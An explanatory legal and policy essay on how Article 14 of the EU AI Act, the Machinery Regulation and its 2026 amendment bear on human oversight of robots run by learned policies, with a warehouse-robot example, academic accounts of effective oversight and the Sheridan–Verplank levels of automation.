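# Levels of automation, supervisory control and effective human oversight of autonomous robots under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

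## Article 14 and the robots it applies to

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since August 2024) covers human oversight. It requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can monitor, understand, override and stop them during use. "High-risk" is the most strictly regulated legal class of AI that the Act allows on the market. It includes some AI that controls machines, including robots, as well as AI that screens job applicants or identifies faces. Since the 1960s, human-factors engineers have studied how people supervise automatic machines and how quickly and reliably they step in when something goes wrong, but Article 14 does not specify how fast or reliable human intervention must be.

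Suppose a warehouse uses a robot with a wheeled base, an arm and a gripper to fetch crates from shelves and bring them to a packing station. Human pickers walk the same aisles. An overseer watches the robot's camera feeds over a network from a control room in another town. She can pause the robot, stop it, or take over with a joystick.

A learned policy, which is a control program trained from data instead of written by hand, moves this robot. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and measured joint angles and outputs the next small movement of the wheels, arm and gripper. The training data might be thousands of recordings of people steering the robot through the same job. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to what the people did. Nobody writes a rule such as "if the crate tilts, turn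 the wrist", so an engineer has no such rule to look up after an accident. The robot's movements are also hard to predict in situations unlike the training data.

The robot's policy runs in a control loop that reads the sensors, computes a movement and sends it to the motors. This loop commonly repeats tens of times a second, and a faster loop beneath it holds each motor to its target. The overseer watches from outside the loop, with a slight delay. She judges whether the movement looks right, and can intervene only by interrupting it.

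### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the example, the robot's manufacturer is the provider and the warehouse company is the deployer.

Paragraph 1 of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from the intended use and any misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

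Paragraph 3 divides the oversight measures by who carries them out. The provider builds some into the system before sale, where technically feasible, and leaves others for the deployer to put in place. It may use one kind or both, but it must identify all the measures before sale. For the warehouse robot, the built-in measures might be the stop command on the console, a cap on the arm's speed, and an alert when the grip force is abnormal. The measures left to the warehouse company might be a trained person at the desk and a network connection at least as fast as the manual specifies.

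Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be in a position to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to lean too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
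- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (roughly, a condition in which the hazard is no longer developing).

Much of the list in Article 14(4) suits systems that give a person a score or recommendation and then wait, so it only partly fits robots. A warehouse robot's output is movement, at tens of commands a second, and an overseer can't undo the harm once a crate has fallen on someone's foot. Oversight of a robot therefore depends mostly on monitoring it and being able to stop it.

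Recitals explain an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they create no duties of their own. *Recital 73*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its site, accompanies this article and calls for operational constraints that the system itself cannot override. In the example, the learned policy should not be able to lift the speed cap. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", and it qualifies both demands with "appropriate". The word "when" is the closest that either the article or the recital comes to addressing timing.

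Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The warehouse company must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at the workplace. Within the provider's instructions, it may organise its staff as it chooses. Article 26 doesn't specify how many robots one overseer may watch, or for how long at a stretch.

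Under this division, neither the provider nor the deployer controls everything that determines whether the overseer could stop the robot in time. The provider designs the brakes and the console, while the deployer is responsible for the network and the overseer's alertness.

### Real-time oversight is a reading of the text

Article 14 requires that human oversight of the systems it covers be possible "during the period in which they are in use", but it does not contain the words "real-time oversight". On a literal reading, a manager who reviews a robot's logs every evening is overseeing it during that period, although she cannot command its arm while it is moving.

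The stop function in paragraph 4(e), read together with the purpose in paragraph 2, suggests that oversight must happen in real time. An overseer can interrupt an operation only while it is going on, and a stop that comes after a robot arm has struck a picker is too late to prevent the injury. This reading is hard to avoid for a robot that works among people. However, Article 14 does not set a maximum delay between hazard and halt, or specify what share of hazards an overseer must catch.

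Article 14 does set a number in paragraph 5, which generally requires at least two competent people to verify a remote biometric identification match separately before the deployer acts on it. The article probably sets no time limit because EU product law tends to state its requirements in general terms and leave the figures to harmonised standards. These are European standards that give a product a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. It lists one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, as published in October 2026 and the rest as still in development.

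Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The same robot therefore needs more oversight in an aisle full of warehouse workers than behind a locked fence, and more if it plans its own route than if it follows a painted line. The article does not provide a scale for measuring autonomy.

The abilities in paragraph 4 apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that one of them matters little for its product, or that a certain tool would cost more than the risk justifies. The robot's manufacturer could argue, for instance, that a remote stop with a two-second delay is good enough because a scanner on the base stops the robot faster than any person could. That may well be right, but Article 14 gives an assessor nothing to test the argument against except the general aim of preventing or minimising risk.

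### When a robot counts as high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a robot is not high-risk just because a neural network runs it. High-risk robots usually qualify under Article 6(1), which covers products. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) split Article 6(1) into two conditions that must both hold. The AI system must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, a check involving an outside organisation, usually a notified body.

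The guidelines have limited authority. Their general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The draft also predates a July 2026 amendment that reworded one of the definitions it explains.

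A component can meet the definition of "safety component" in two ways. The first is that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce a risk. The European Commission's example from machinery is a camera system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. The second is that its failure may endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. An AI system that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy qualifies if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. By the same logic, the warehouse robot's learned policy is a safety component even if its only job is to move crates, since a wrong movement can break someone's arm. The July amendment kept this second route. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies.

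The warehouse robot is more likely to fail the condition on third-party assessment. The relevant law for most industrial robots is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex I lists the product categories that need special assessment procedures. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. It also includes machinery with such systems embedded in it, but only in respect of those systems. Part B includes protective devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions.

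According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), Part A products always need a notified body, and Part B products need one unless the manufacturer fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Under the draft classification guidelines, both parts meet the condition, because a manufacturer's choice of procedure does not change the risk class.

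The robot's legal status depends on how its manufacturer has arranged its safety. If an ordinary laser scanner, with no machine learning, stops the robot when a person comes near, and the learned policy only handles crates, then no machine learning ensures a safety function. The robot itself is not listed in Annex I either, so its policy is not high-risk under Article 6(1), however much damage the arm could do. If a neural network instead detects people in the camera images and triggers the stop, that network ensures a safety function. If its behaviour is also "self-evolving", the manufacturer needs a notified body and the network is high-risk.

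The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network with fixed weights. The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the vast majority of deployed AI systems are of this kind, learning during training and then running with fixed weights. Intertek favours interpreting the term by what a system is capable of, not only by when it learns, and under that interpretation a network with fixed weights could still be self-evolving.

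The Regulation's wording gives some support to both readings. Its safety requirements refer to a machine's "learning phase" and to an "intended evolution" of its behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale, which suggests a system that keeps changing after sale. But one of the grounds for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk of new technology, and freezing the weights does little to remove that uncertainty. The narrow reading would also produce an odd result. A frozen person-detection network sold as a separate device would probably still fall under Part B. If the manufacturer built the same network into its own robot, it might fall under neither Part, because the Regulation reserves the term "safety component" for things independently placed on the market.

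Four manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to postpone the two machine-learning entries by at least 24 months, arguing that the meaning of the entries was not settled, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. The associations dropped the request from an updated paper in March 2026 without giving a reason.

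Official guidance does not yet cover AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of its guide on 5 November 2026. All four are on other subjects, and the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Under the original Act, Article 14 would have applied directly to a robot that met both conditions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI that is high-risk because of a Section B product. These include the classification rule in Article 6(1) but not Article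 14. The robot with the camera-based stop can still be high-risk, but the requirements for it as a high-risk system have to come from another law.

That law is to be the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to it through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must ensure that the relevant requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes Article 14, "are reflected", and they must also reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards gets the presumption of conformity.

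Article 26 is missing from the list of provisions that the delegated acts must carry over. On a literal reading, the transfer covers what the manufacturer builds but not the warehouse company's duty to assign a competent, trained overseer with real authority. Employers still have their general duties under workplace safety law.

The legislators explain in recital 42 that applying both regulations to the same machine might create overlaps, that the machinery sector has its own character, and that the rules for AI-enabled machinery needed simplifying. They also insist on a level of protection "consistent" with that of the AI Act.

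The ETUC, writing in Social Europe, doubts that this will hold. It describes a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the driver has to slam on the brakes. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The ETUC blames sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. It argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It adds that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. It also fears that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could remove systems like the forklift's from the high-risk class.

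The unions have a good case on duplication, since Recital 37 of the amending regulation lists ways companies could already include AI risks in their existing assessments. But the unions' description of the Machinery Regulation is too negative. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, the 2023 regulation already forbids actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, and it requires that people can correct the machine at all times. It also requires the missing record, which the manufacturer's system must keep for a year. However, that record serves only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the forklift driver and the safety representative might never see it.

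The two-year wait that the ETUC calls a limbo is also a smaller loss than it sounds, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for every Annex I product to 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, and the delegated acts must apply by that day. The main uncertainty is what the acts will contain, because "relevant" requirements that "are reflected" need not be the same requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, takes the aim to be reorganising the obligations, not eliminating them, but it too expects the practical effect to depend on the content of the delegated acts (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The ETUC reports that the Commission has launched its proposal, and it wants a timetable with milestones well before the deadline.

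### Robots that Article 14 still reaches directly

Article 14 most clearly covers medical robots. The EU's medical device laws remain in Section A, so the article will apply directly to a surgical robot if its AI is a safety component and the device needs assessment by a notified body. However, its requirements for these robots may be reduced before they first apply. A new Article 2(13) instructs the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where companies may set aside parts of Articles 9 to 15 because a Section A law already protects people equally well.

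The warehouse robot's wireless link does not make Article 14 apply to it, even though radio equipment law is also in Section A. The European Union's amendment disregards third-party assessments that a product needs solely because of risks such as radio interference, and the radio rules let manufacturers assess the safety of their own products.

Annex III instead classifies systems by their purpose, whatever kind of product contains them. A security robot that identifies passers-by from their faces performs remote biometric identification, and Article 14 applies directly to that function. If the warehouse robot's cameras also fed a system that evaluated the pickers' performance, that system would be high-risk under the employment heading, since the exemption for Section B products covers only classification under Article 6(1). Article 14 would then require oversight of the evaluations but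 not of the robot's arm.

| Robot | Route to high-risk status | Does Article 14 apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot with a conventional safety scanner | None under Article 6(1) | No | – |
| Warehouse robot in which self-evolving machine learning triggers the safety stop | Annex I, Section B (machinery) | No; delegated acts must carry over the relevant requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
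| Surgical robot that needs a notified body, with AI as a safety component | Annex I, Section A (medical devices) | Yes, unless a delegated act limits it | 2 August 2028 |
| Security robot that identifies faces at a distance | Annex III (biometrics) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

For the two robots that Article 14 applies to directly, the dates matter mainly for new designs. A provider that lawfully placed one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Manufacturers often retrain learned policies, sometimes without changing the hardware, and the amendment does not settle whether new weights count as a significant change.

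## What makes oversight effective

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but the AI Act does not define the word. Researchers have proposed several definitions, while critics doubt that rules of this kind make anyone safer. Four situations in the warehouse show where they differ:

- Late stop: an alert overseer sees the arm swing towards a picker and presses stop at once, but the command crosses a slow network and reaches the robot after the arm has hit him.
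- Blind spot: the stop button works instantly, but the picker is kneeling behind a shelf where no camera can see him.
- Quiet shift: the overseer watches for months and never needs to act, because the robot is safe.
- Constant stopping: the overseer stops the robot so often that it delivers hardly any crates.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. On their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

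- Causal power: she can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects, and above all to the risk. A stop button may give her this power over a factory robot, but a broken one leaves her a mere observer.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
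- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests such as those of the system's users.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has the right intentions.

In the late-stop case, the overseer can stop the robot but cannot prevent the injury, so she lacks causal power however quickly she reacts. Sterz and colleagues give the similar example of an override option that exists only for a split second. Their definition also implies that she is not morally responsible for failing to prevent the injury. In the blind-spot case, she lacks epistemic access.

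An overseer can be fully effective even if she never has to intervene, because the conditions for effective oversight concern what she could do. But watching a safe robot for months is the kind of work that weakens self-control, so a record without incidents is not evidence that she would react if something went wrong.

An overseer might constantly stop the robot for several reasons. If every stop prevents an accident, she meets all four conditions and the problem lies with the robot. If she can't tell a harmless wobble from a dangerous swing, she lacks epistemic access. She might also be stopping the robot to feel needed, a motive that Sterz and colleagues mention, in which case her intentions don't fit the role.

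Sterz and colleagues compare their conditions for effective oversight with Article 14 and find that most of the list in paragraph 4 fits them. Overriding and stopping the system require causal power and self-control, while understanding, monitoring and interpreting it require epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias bears on both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart, because the law deals with actions more than motives. They point out that the Act's penalties encourage compliance, but these penalties fall on companies and reach the overseer only through her employer.

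They also find the list badly organised. It mixes concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limitations. It singles out automation bias, which is only one of many psychological effects that matter, and omits the system's inputs. This omission matters for robots because an overseer who knows that a camera lens is dirty can expect errors before they show in the arm's movements.

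The main weakness of the four conditions is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective when she is effective enough for the context, but they deliberately leave open how much is enough. An assessor could use the conditions to work out why the late stop failed, but not to decide how much network delay to accept.

### Oversight and control

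Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that laws and standards confuse control with oversight. By "control" they mean operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and includes finding failures, repairing the damage and giving companies reasons to avoid a repeat. They also count real-time monitoring by a person as a kind of oversight, but that person can prevent harm only by triggering a control.

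A manager who reads the robot's logs every evening has oversight without control, because what she learns may help her prevent later accidents but comes too late to prevent one that day. Although Article 14 is titled "Human oversight", it mostly requires control in this sense for a robot that works among people.

Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of all oversight, and the overseer in the blind spot lacks it. Real-time intervention also fails if harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react, or faster than the control system can respond. In the late stop, the control system was too slow even though the person reacted quickly enough, so an assessor who tested only the overseer's reactions would miss the problem.

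The paper puts the burden of proof on the developer or deployer, who must make a case that the oversight arrangements are sufficient for the risk. Pointing to a human in the loop is not enough. For each method of supervision, the paper calls for a record of the risks it addresses, the person's role, the conditions under which it works, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it. The warehouse robot's record might state the longest network delay at which a remote stop still works, which an assessor could check.

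The case for oversight can also stop being valid when the conditions of use change. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take the wheel, but which is then used to transport children, who can't. A warehouse company makes a similar change if it moves its control room from the next floor to another town, even if the robot and its software stay the same.

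### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains that the purpose of such control is to avoid responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a machine does. Avoiding these gaps is a different goal from reducing harm.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts two necessary conditions for such control from philosophical work on free will. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. It must do so in a wide range of circumstances, not just those that happen to arise. The paper's example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from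 huskies but was only detecting snow in the background. A warehouse robot that had learned to stop for yellow vests instead of people would have the same defect, and its operators might not notice until a visitor came in without a vest.

The second condition, tracing, requires that people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If they fail through no fault of his own, responsibility may lie with the designers or others who worked on the aircraft.

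Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be in the loop without having control, for instance if they only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Sterz and colleagues, however, accept hitting a stop button by reflex as effective oversight. These positions differ less than they seem to, because the person in Sterz and colleagues' example has realised that the robot is about to injure a worker, while the person watching the light may not know what it means.

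In the late stop, tracing leads to whoever approved the slow network rather than to the overseer. Tracking fails because the robot kept moving when there was a strong reason to stop. A laser scanner on the base would fix the tracking failure both here and in the blind spot, without any help from the overseer. A robot on a quiet shift may satisfy both conditions, but only if it would also have responded to hazards that never occurred. Constant stopping is harder to judge, because the robot and its overseer together respond to the reasons for avoiding collisions, and failing to deliver crates is hardly a moral failure.

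The scanner example also shows why this account can't serve as a definition for Article 14. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system can be under meaningful human control without following its operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently follows those of other people, such as designers or legislators. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, and a designer who no longer works on the system is not overseeing it.

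### The case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

Green's first objection to human oversight policies is that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do overrule risk-assessment algorithms, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release.

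His second objection is that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift the blame for their errors. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of these doubts. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses twelve flawed assumptions, including that operators have the authority and tools to intervene and the time to think. In Poland, job-centre advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS also cites the Uber test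 car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show. US investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to ensure that she was paying attention.

Most of this evidence concerns decisions about individuals, and the EDPS expressly excludes robotics. Green's first objection applies only partly to robots. It is easier to see that a robot arm is about to hit someone than to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, but the overseer has far less time, and studies of people monitoring machines are better evidence on that point. His second objection applies almost unchanged. A manufacturer could justify selling an unreliable robot by saying that someone is watching it, and if the overseer then stopped it too late, she could be blamed in the accident report for reacting slowly.

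Defenders of oversight can fairly reply, as Sterz and colleagues do, that the evidence is mixed, because people sometimes catch a machine's errors. Green acknowledges one such case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues add that the two sides must define effectiveness before they can argue productively. That is true, but defenders can also use a definition to dismiss any criticism, by answering that a failed overseer must have lacked one of the four conditions. Green could accept all four conditions and still object that overseers seldom meet them.

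The Act partly addresses the worry about faulty systems. Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so a manufacturer can't cite the overseer as a substitute for a reliable robot. It is unclear whether companies and authorities will put reliability first in practice.

Another reply is to assume that overseers will make mistakes and design the organisation accordingly. The EDPS presents the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which includes rotating overseers, sharing decisions among several people and publishing how overseers perform in tests. Published test results would be useful in overseeing robots. Shared decisions would suit a review of the robot's logs but not an emergency stop, because the picker could lose his arm while the overseer waits for a colleague to agree.

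Green would also keep human oversight, but he wants agencies to show that people can oversee an algorithm, and then to obtain public approval, before adopting it. Manheim and Homewood also want evidence of this kind, but don't require public approval. Much of the dispute is therefore about who has to prove what, and Green assumes that oversight doesn't work until someone shows that it does.

### Two readings of "effectively"

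On one reading of Article 14, oversight is effective if the overseer has the means to intervene. Paragraphs 1 and 4 support this reading because they concern how people "can" oversee the system and what they must be "enabled" to do. Paragraph 2 refers to preventing harm, but only as an "aim".

On the other reading, oversight is effective only if interventions actually reduce harm. The word "effectively" and the phrase "prevent or minimise" in paragraph 2 both favour this reading. The EDPS similarly defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", although it says it is not offering a legal interpretation.

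The first reading is plausible only if the means of intervening must be good enough to prevent a particular harm in particular conditions. If any means were enough, the overseers in the late stop and the blind spot would both count as effective, because each has a working button, and the word "effectively" would add nothing. Sterz and colleagues come close to this stricter requirement when they interpret paragraph 1 as a threshold, under which oversight measures must be capable of reducing risk.

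| Situation | Can the overseer send a stop command? | Could she prevent the harm with it? | Do her interventions reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late stop | Yes | No | At most by limiting the injury |
| Blind spot | Yes | No | No |
| Quiet shift | Yes | Unknown without a test | She makes none |
| Constant stopping | Yes | Yes, if she sees hazards in time | Yes, if some stops prevent accidents |

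Under the first reading, an assessor would examine the console, the camera coverage, the overseer's training and her authority to stop the robot without asking permission. The stricter reading would also require the assessor to choose a harm, such as the arm striking a picker, and determine whether the overseer could anticipate it and stop the robot before contact.

Under the second reading, the assessor would examine the records of accidents, near misses and stops. She would need to know which stops prevented an injury, and how many injuries would have happened with nobody watching. Finding out would mean running the robot unsupervised, which few warehouses will do. The provider must also comply before the sale, when there are no such records. And if a robot were perfectly safe, its records could never show that its overseer was effective, because she would have no injuries to prevent.

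Staged hazards avoid some of these problems. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends regularly introducing artificial anomalies, where safe, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. Both readings lead to this kind of test because it measures whether the overseer's means of oversight would work when she needed them.

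Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation to get a simple score when nothing better is available. Suppose the cameras cover 90% of the places where a hazard could arise, the overseer notices 80% of the hazards they show, and she stops the robot in time in 70% of those cases. She would then prevent about half of the harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). A blind spot would reduce coverage, and a slow network would reduce remediation.

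Constant stopping could still score close to 1 because the formula does not penalise needless stops. The EDPS checklist suggests measuring override frequency, and it warns that a system which needs frequent intervention to work properly or avoid harm should not go into production until its developers have fixed the underlying problem. Green reaches the same conclusion about algorithms that need many overrides. Neither specifies how many interventions are too many. The checklist also sets no target for reaction time or error detection, and the EDPS does not intend it for formal compliance assessments.

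## Levels of automation

Article 14(3) links oversight measures to a system's "level of autonomy". An assessor looking for an existing scale would probably start with the one in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). It has ten levels of automation, which describe how a person and a machine divide decisions and actions.

### The undersea problem

A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance, such as a submersible with a camera and an arm. In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A teleoperator could go deeper without risking anyone's life, but its operator had to cope with murky video, a clumsy arm and delayed signals.

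Undersea vehicles without a cable were especially hard to steer and had been limited to automatic control along simple pre-programmed paths or towards a target. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed laying a "predictor" over the slow video or sonar picture to help the operator steer by hand. In simulations, operators using the predictor had good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible.

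Engineers could not yet build a fully autonomous robot for undersea work, and many of the jobs varied too much for fixed automation, so the practical option was to give the computer part of the job. Designers could use the ten levels to name the arrangements between joystick control and full autonomy.

The table below paraphrases the levels and applies them to the warehouse robot when a pallet blocks its usual aisle.

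| Level | Division of work | What happens at the blocked aisle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it over for execution | The overseer draws a new route and the robot drives it |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The console lists possible routes |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one, which the person need not follow | The console lists routes and recommends one |
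| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The console shows one route, and the overseer enters it or ignores it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The robot waits until she presses "go" |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The robot sets off after a pause unless she rejects the route |
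| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The robot takes a new route and reports it |
| 8 | The computer reports only if the person asks | The overseer can look up the detour in a log |
| 9 | The computer reports only if it decides that the person should know | The robot reports only detours that its software classes as important |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all | The robot may abandon the delivery without telling her |

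Each step up to level 6 gives the computer more of the decision. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. The top four levels do not specify whether the person can interrupt an action that has already started, so a robot at level 8 may or may not have a stop button.

### Four stages

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Their example for the last stage is a photocopier, which may leave sorting and stapling to the user or do both itself.

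The ten levels mainly describe the third stage, choosing an action. For the other stages, the 2000 paper uses a looser range from low to high. The warehouse robot might then look like this:

| Function | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a crate | High: cameras and joint sensors | High: the learned policy | Level 7: the robot acts and the video shows the result | High |
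| Planning a route | Medium: sensors, plus pickers' reports of blocked aisles | Medium: software estimates travel times and the overseer checks for hazards | Level 6: the robot sets off unless she vetoes the route | High |
| Emergency braking | High: laser scanner | High: the scanner compares distances with a limit | Level 8: the robot stops and records the stop in a log | High |

A robot therefore has no single level of automation. The manufacturer could quote the level for route planning, which sounds cautious, even though the arm is more likely to injure someone.

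The braking row also shows that a high level of automation can make a robot safer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens accept high automation where a person would have too little time to respond. Their example is a nuclear reactor that automatically lowers its control rods when it detects a serious fault. If the scanner needed the overseer's approval before braking, the level of automation would be lower and the robot would be much more dangerous.

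The stages fit the learned policy less well. It turns camera images into movements in one pass and may not produce a separate analysis or list of options for the overseer to inspect. An assessor can still write "high" in both columns, but that would not identify a point between analysis and choice where the overseer could step in.

Designers still find it useful to mix levels. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) applied an eight-level NASA scale, which also divides decisions into four steps, to fleets of uncrewed naval boats. The team built one interface that let the operator choose among tasks the system proposed, and another that let the system choose and act while the operator could intervene afterwards. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that grew from low urgency to an acute threat, and neither interface was better throughout. The team then designed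 a mixed version that left most of the observing and interpreting to the system but gave the operator more control over critical actions. Two more experts evaluated it and also preferred different levels for different steps. Four experts' opinions are thin evidence, and the study did not measure whether anyone intervened in time.

### Sharing and trading control

The 1978 report also distinguished sharing control from trading it. In its definitions, a person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes these definitions.

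A car can combine shared and traded control. If the steering wheel gently pushes the driver back towards the middle of the lane, driver and car share the steering. If adaptive cruise control also manages the speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead, they trade control of the speed. A warning light is not shared control, because the driver must still decide and act alone. Automatic emergency braking is traded control in which the car takes over without the driver's approval and overrides the driver.

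The warehouse robot mostly uses traded control. The policy moves the arm until the overseer takes the joystick, and the scanner can take control of the wheels from both. The robot would use shared control if its software combined her joystick movements with the policy's commands.

This difference affects how easily a person can step in. A driver who shares the steering already has her hands on the wheel, but someone taking back traded control has to get into position first. The equipment may also need to adjust. With an undersea arm developed at MIT in the late 1970s, the operator could take over from the computer at once by pulling a control stick, but by then the stick and the arm might be in different positions, and the system had to resolve the mismatch.

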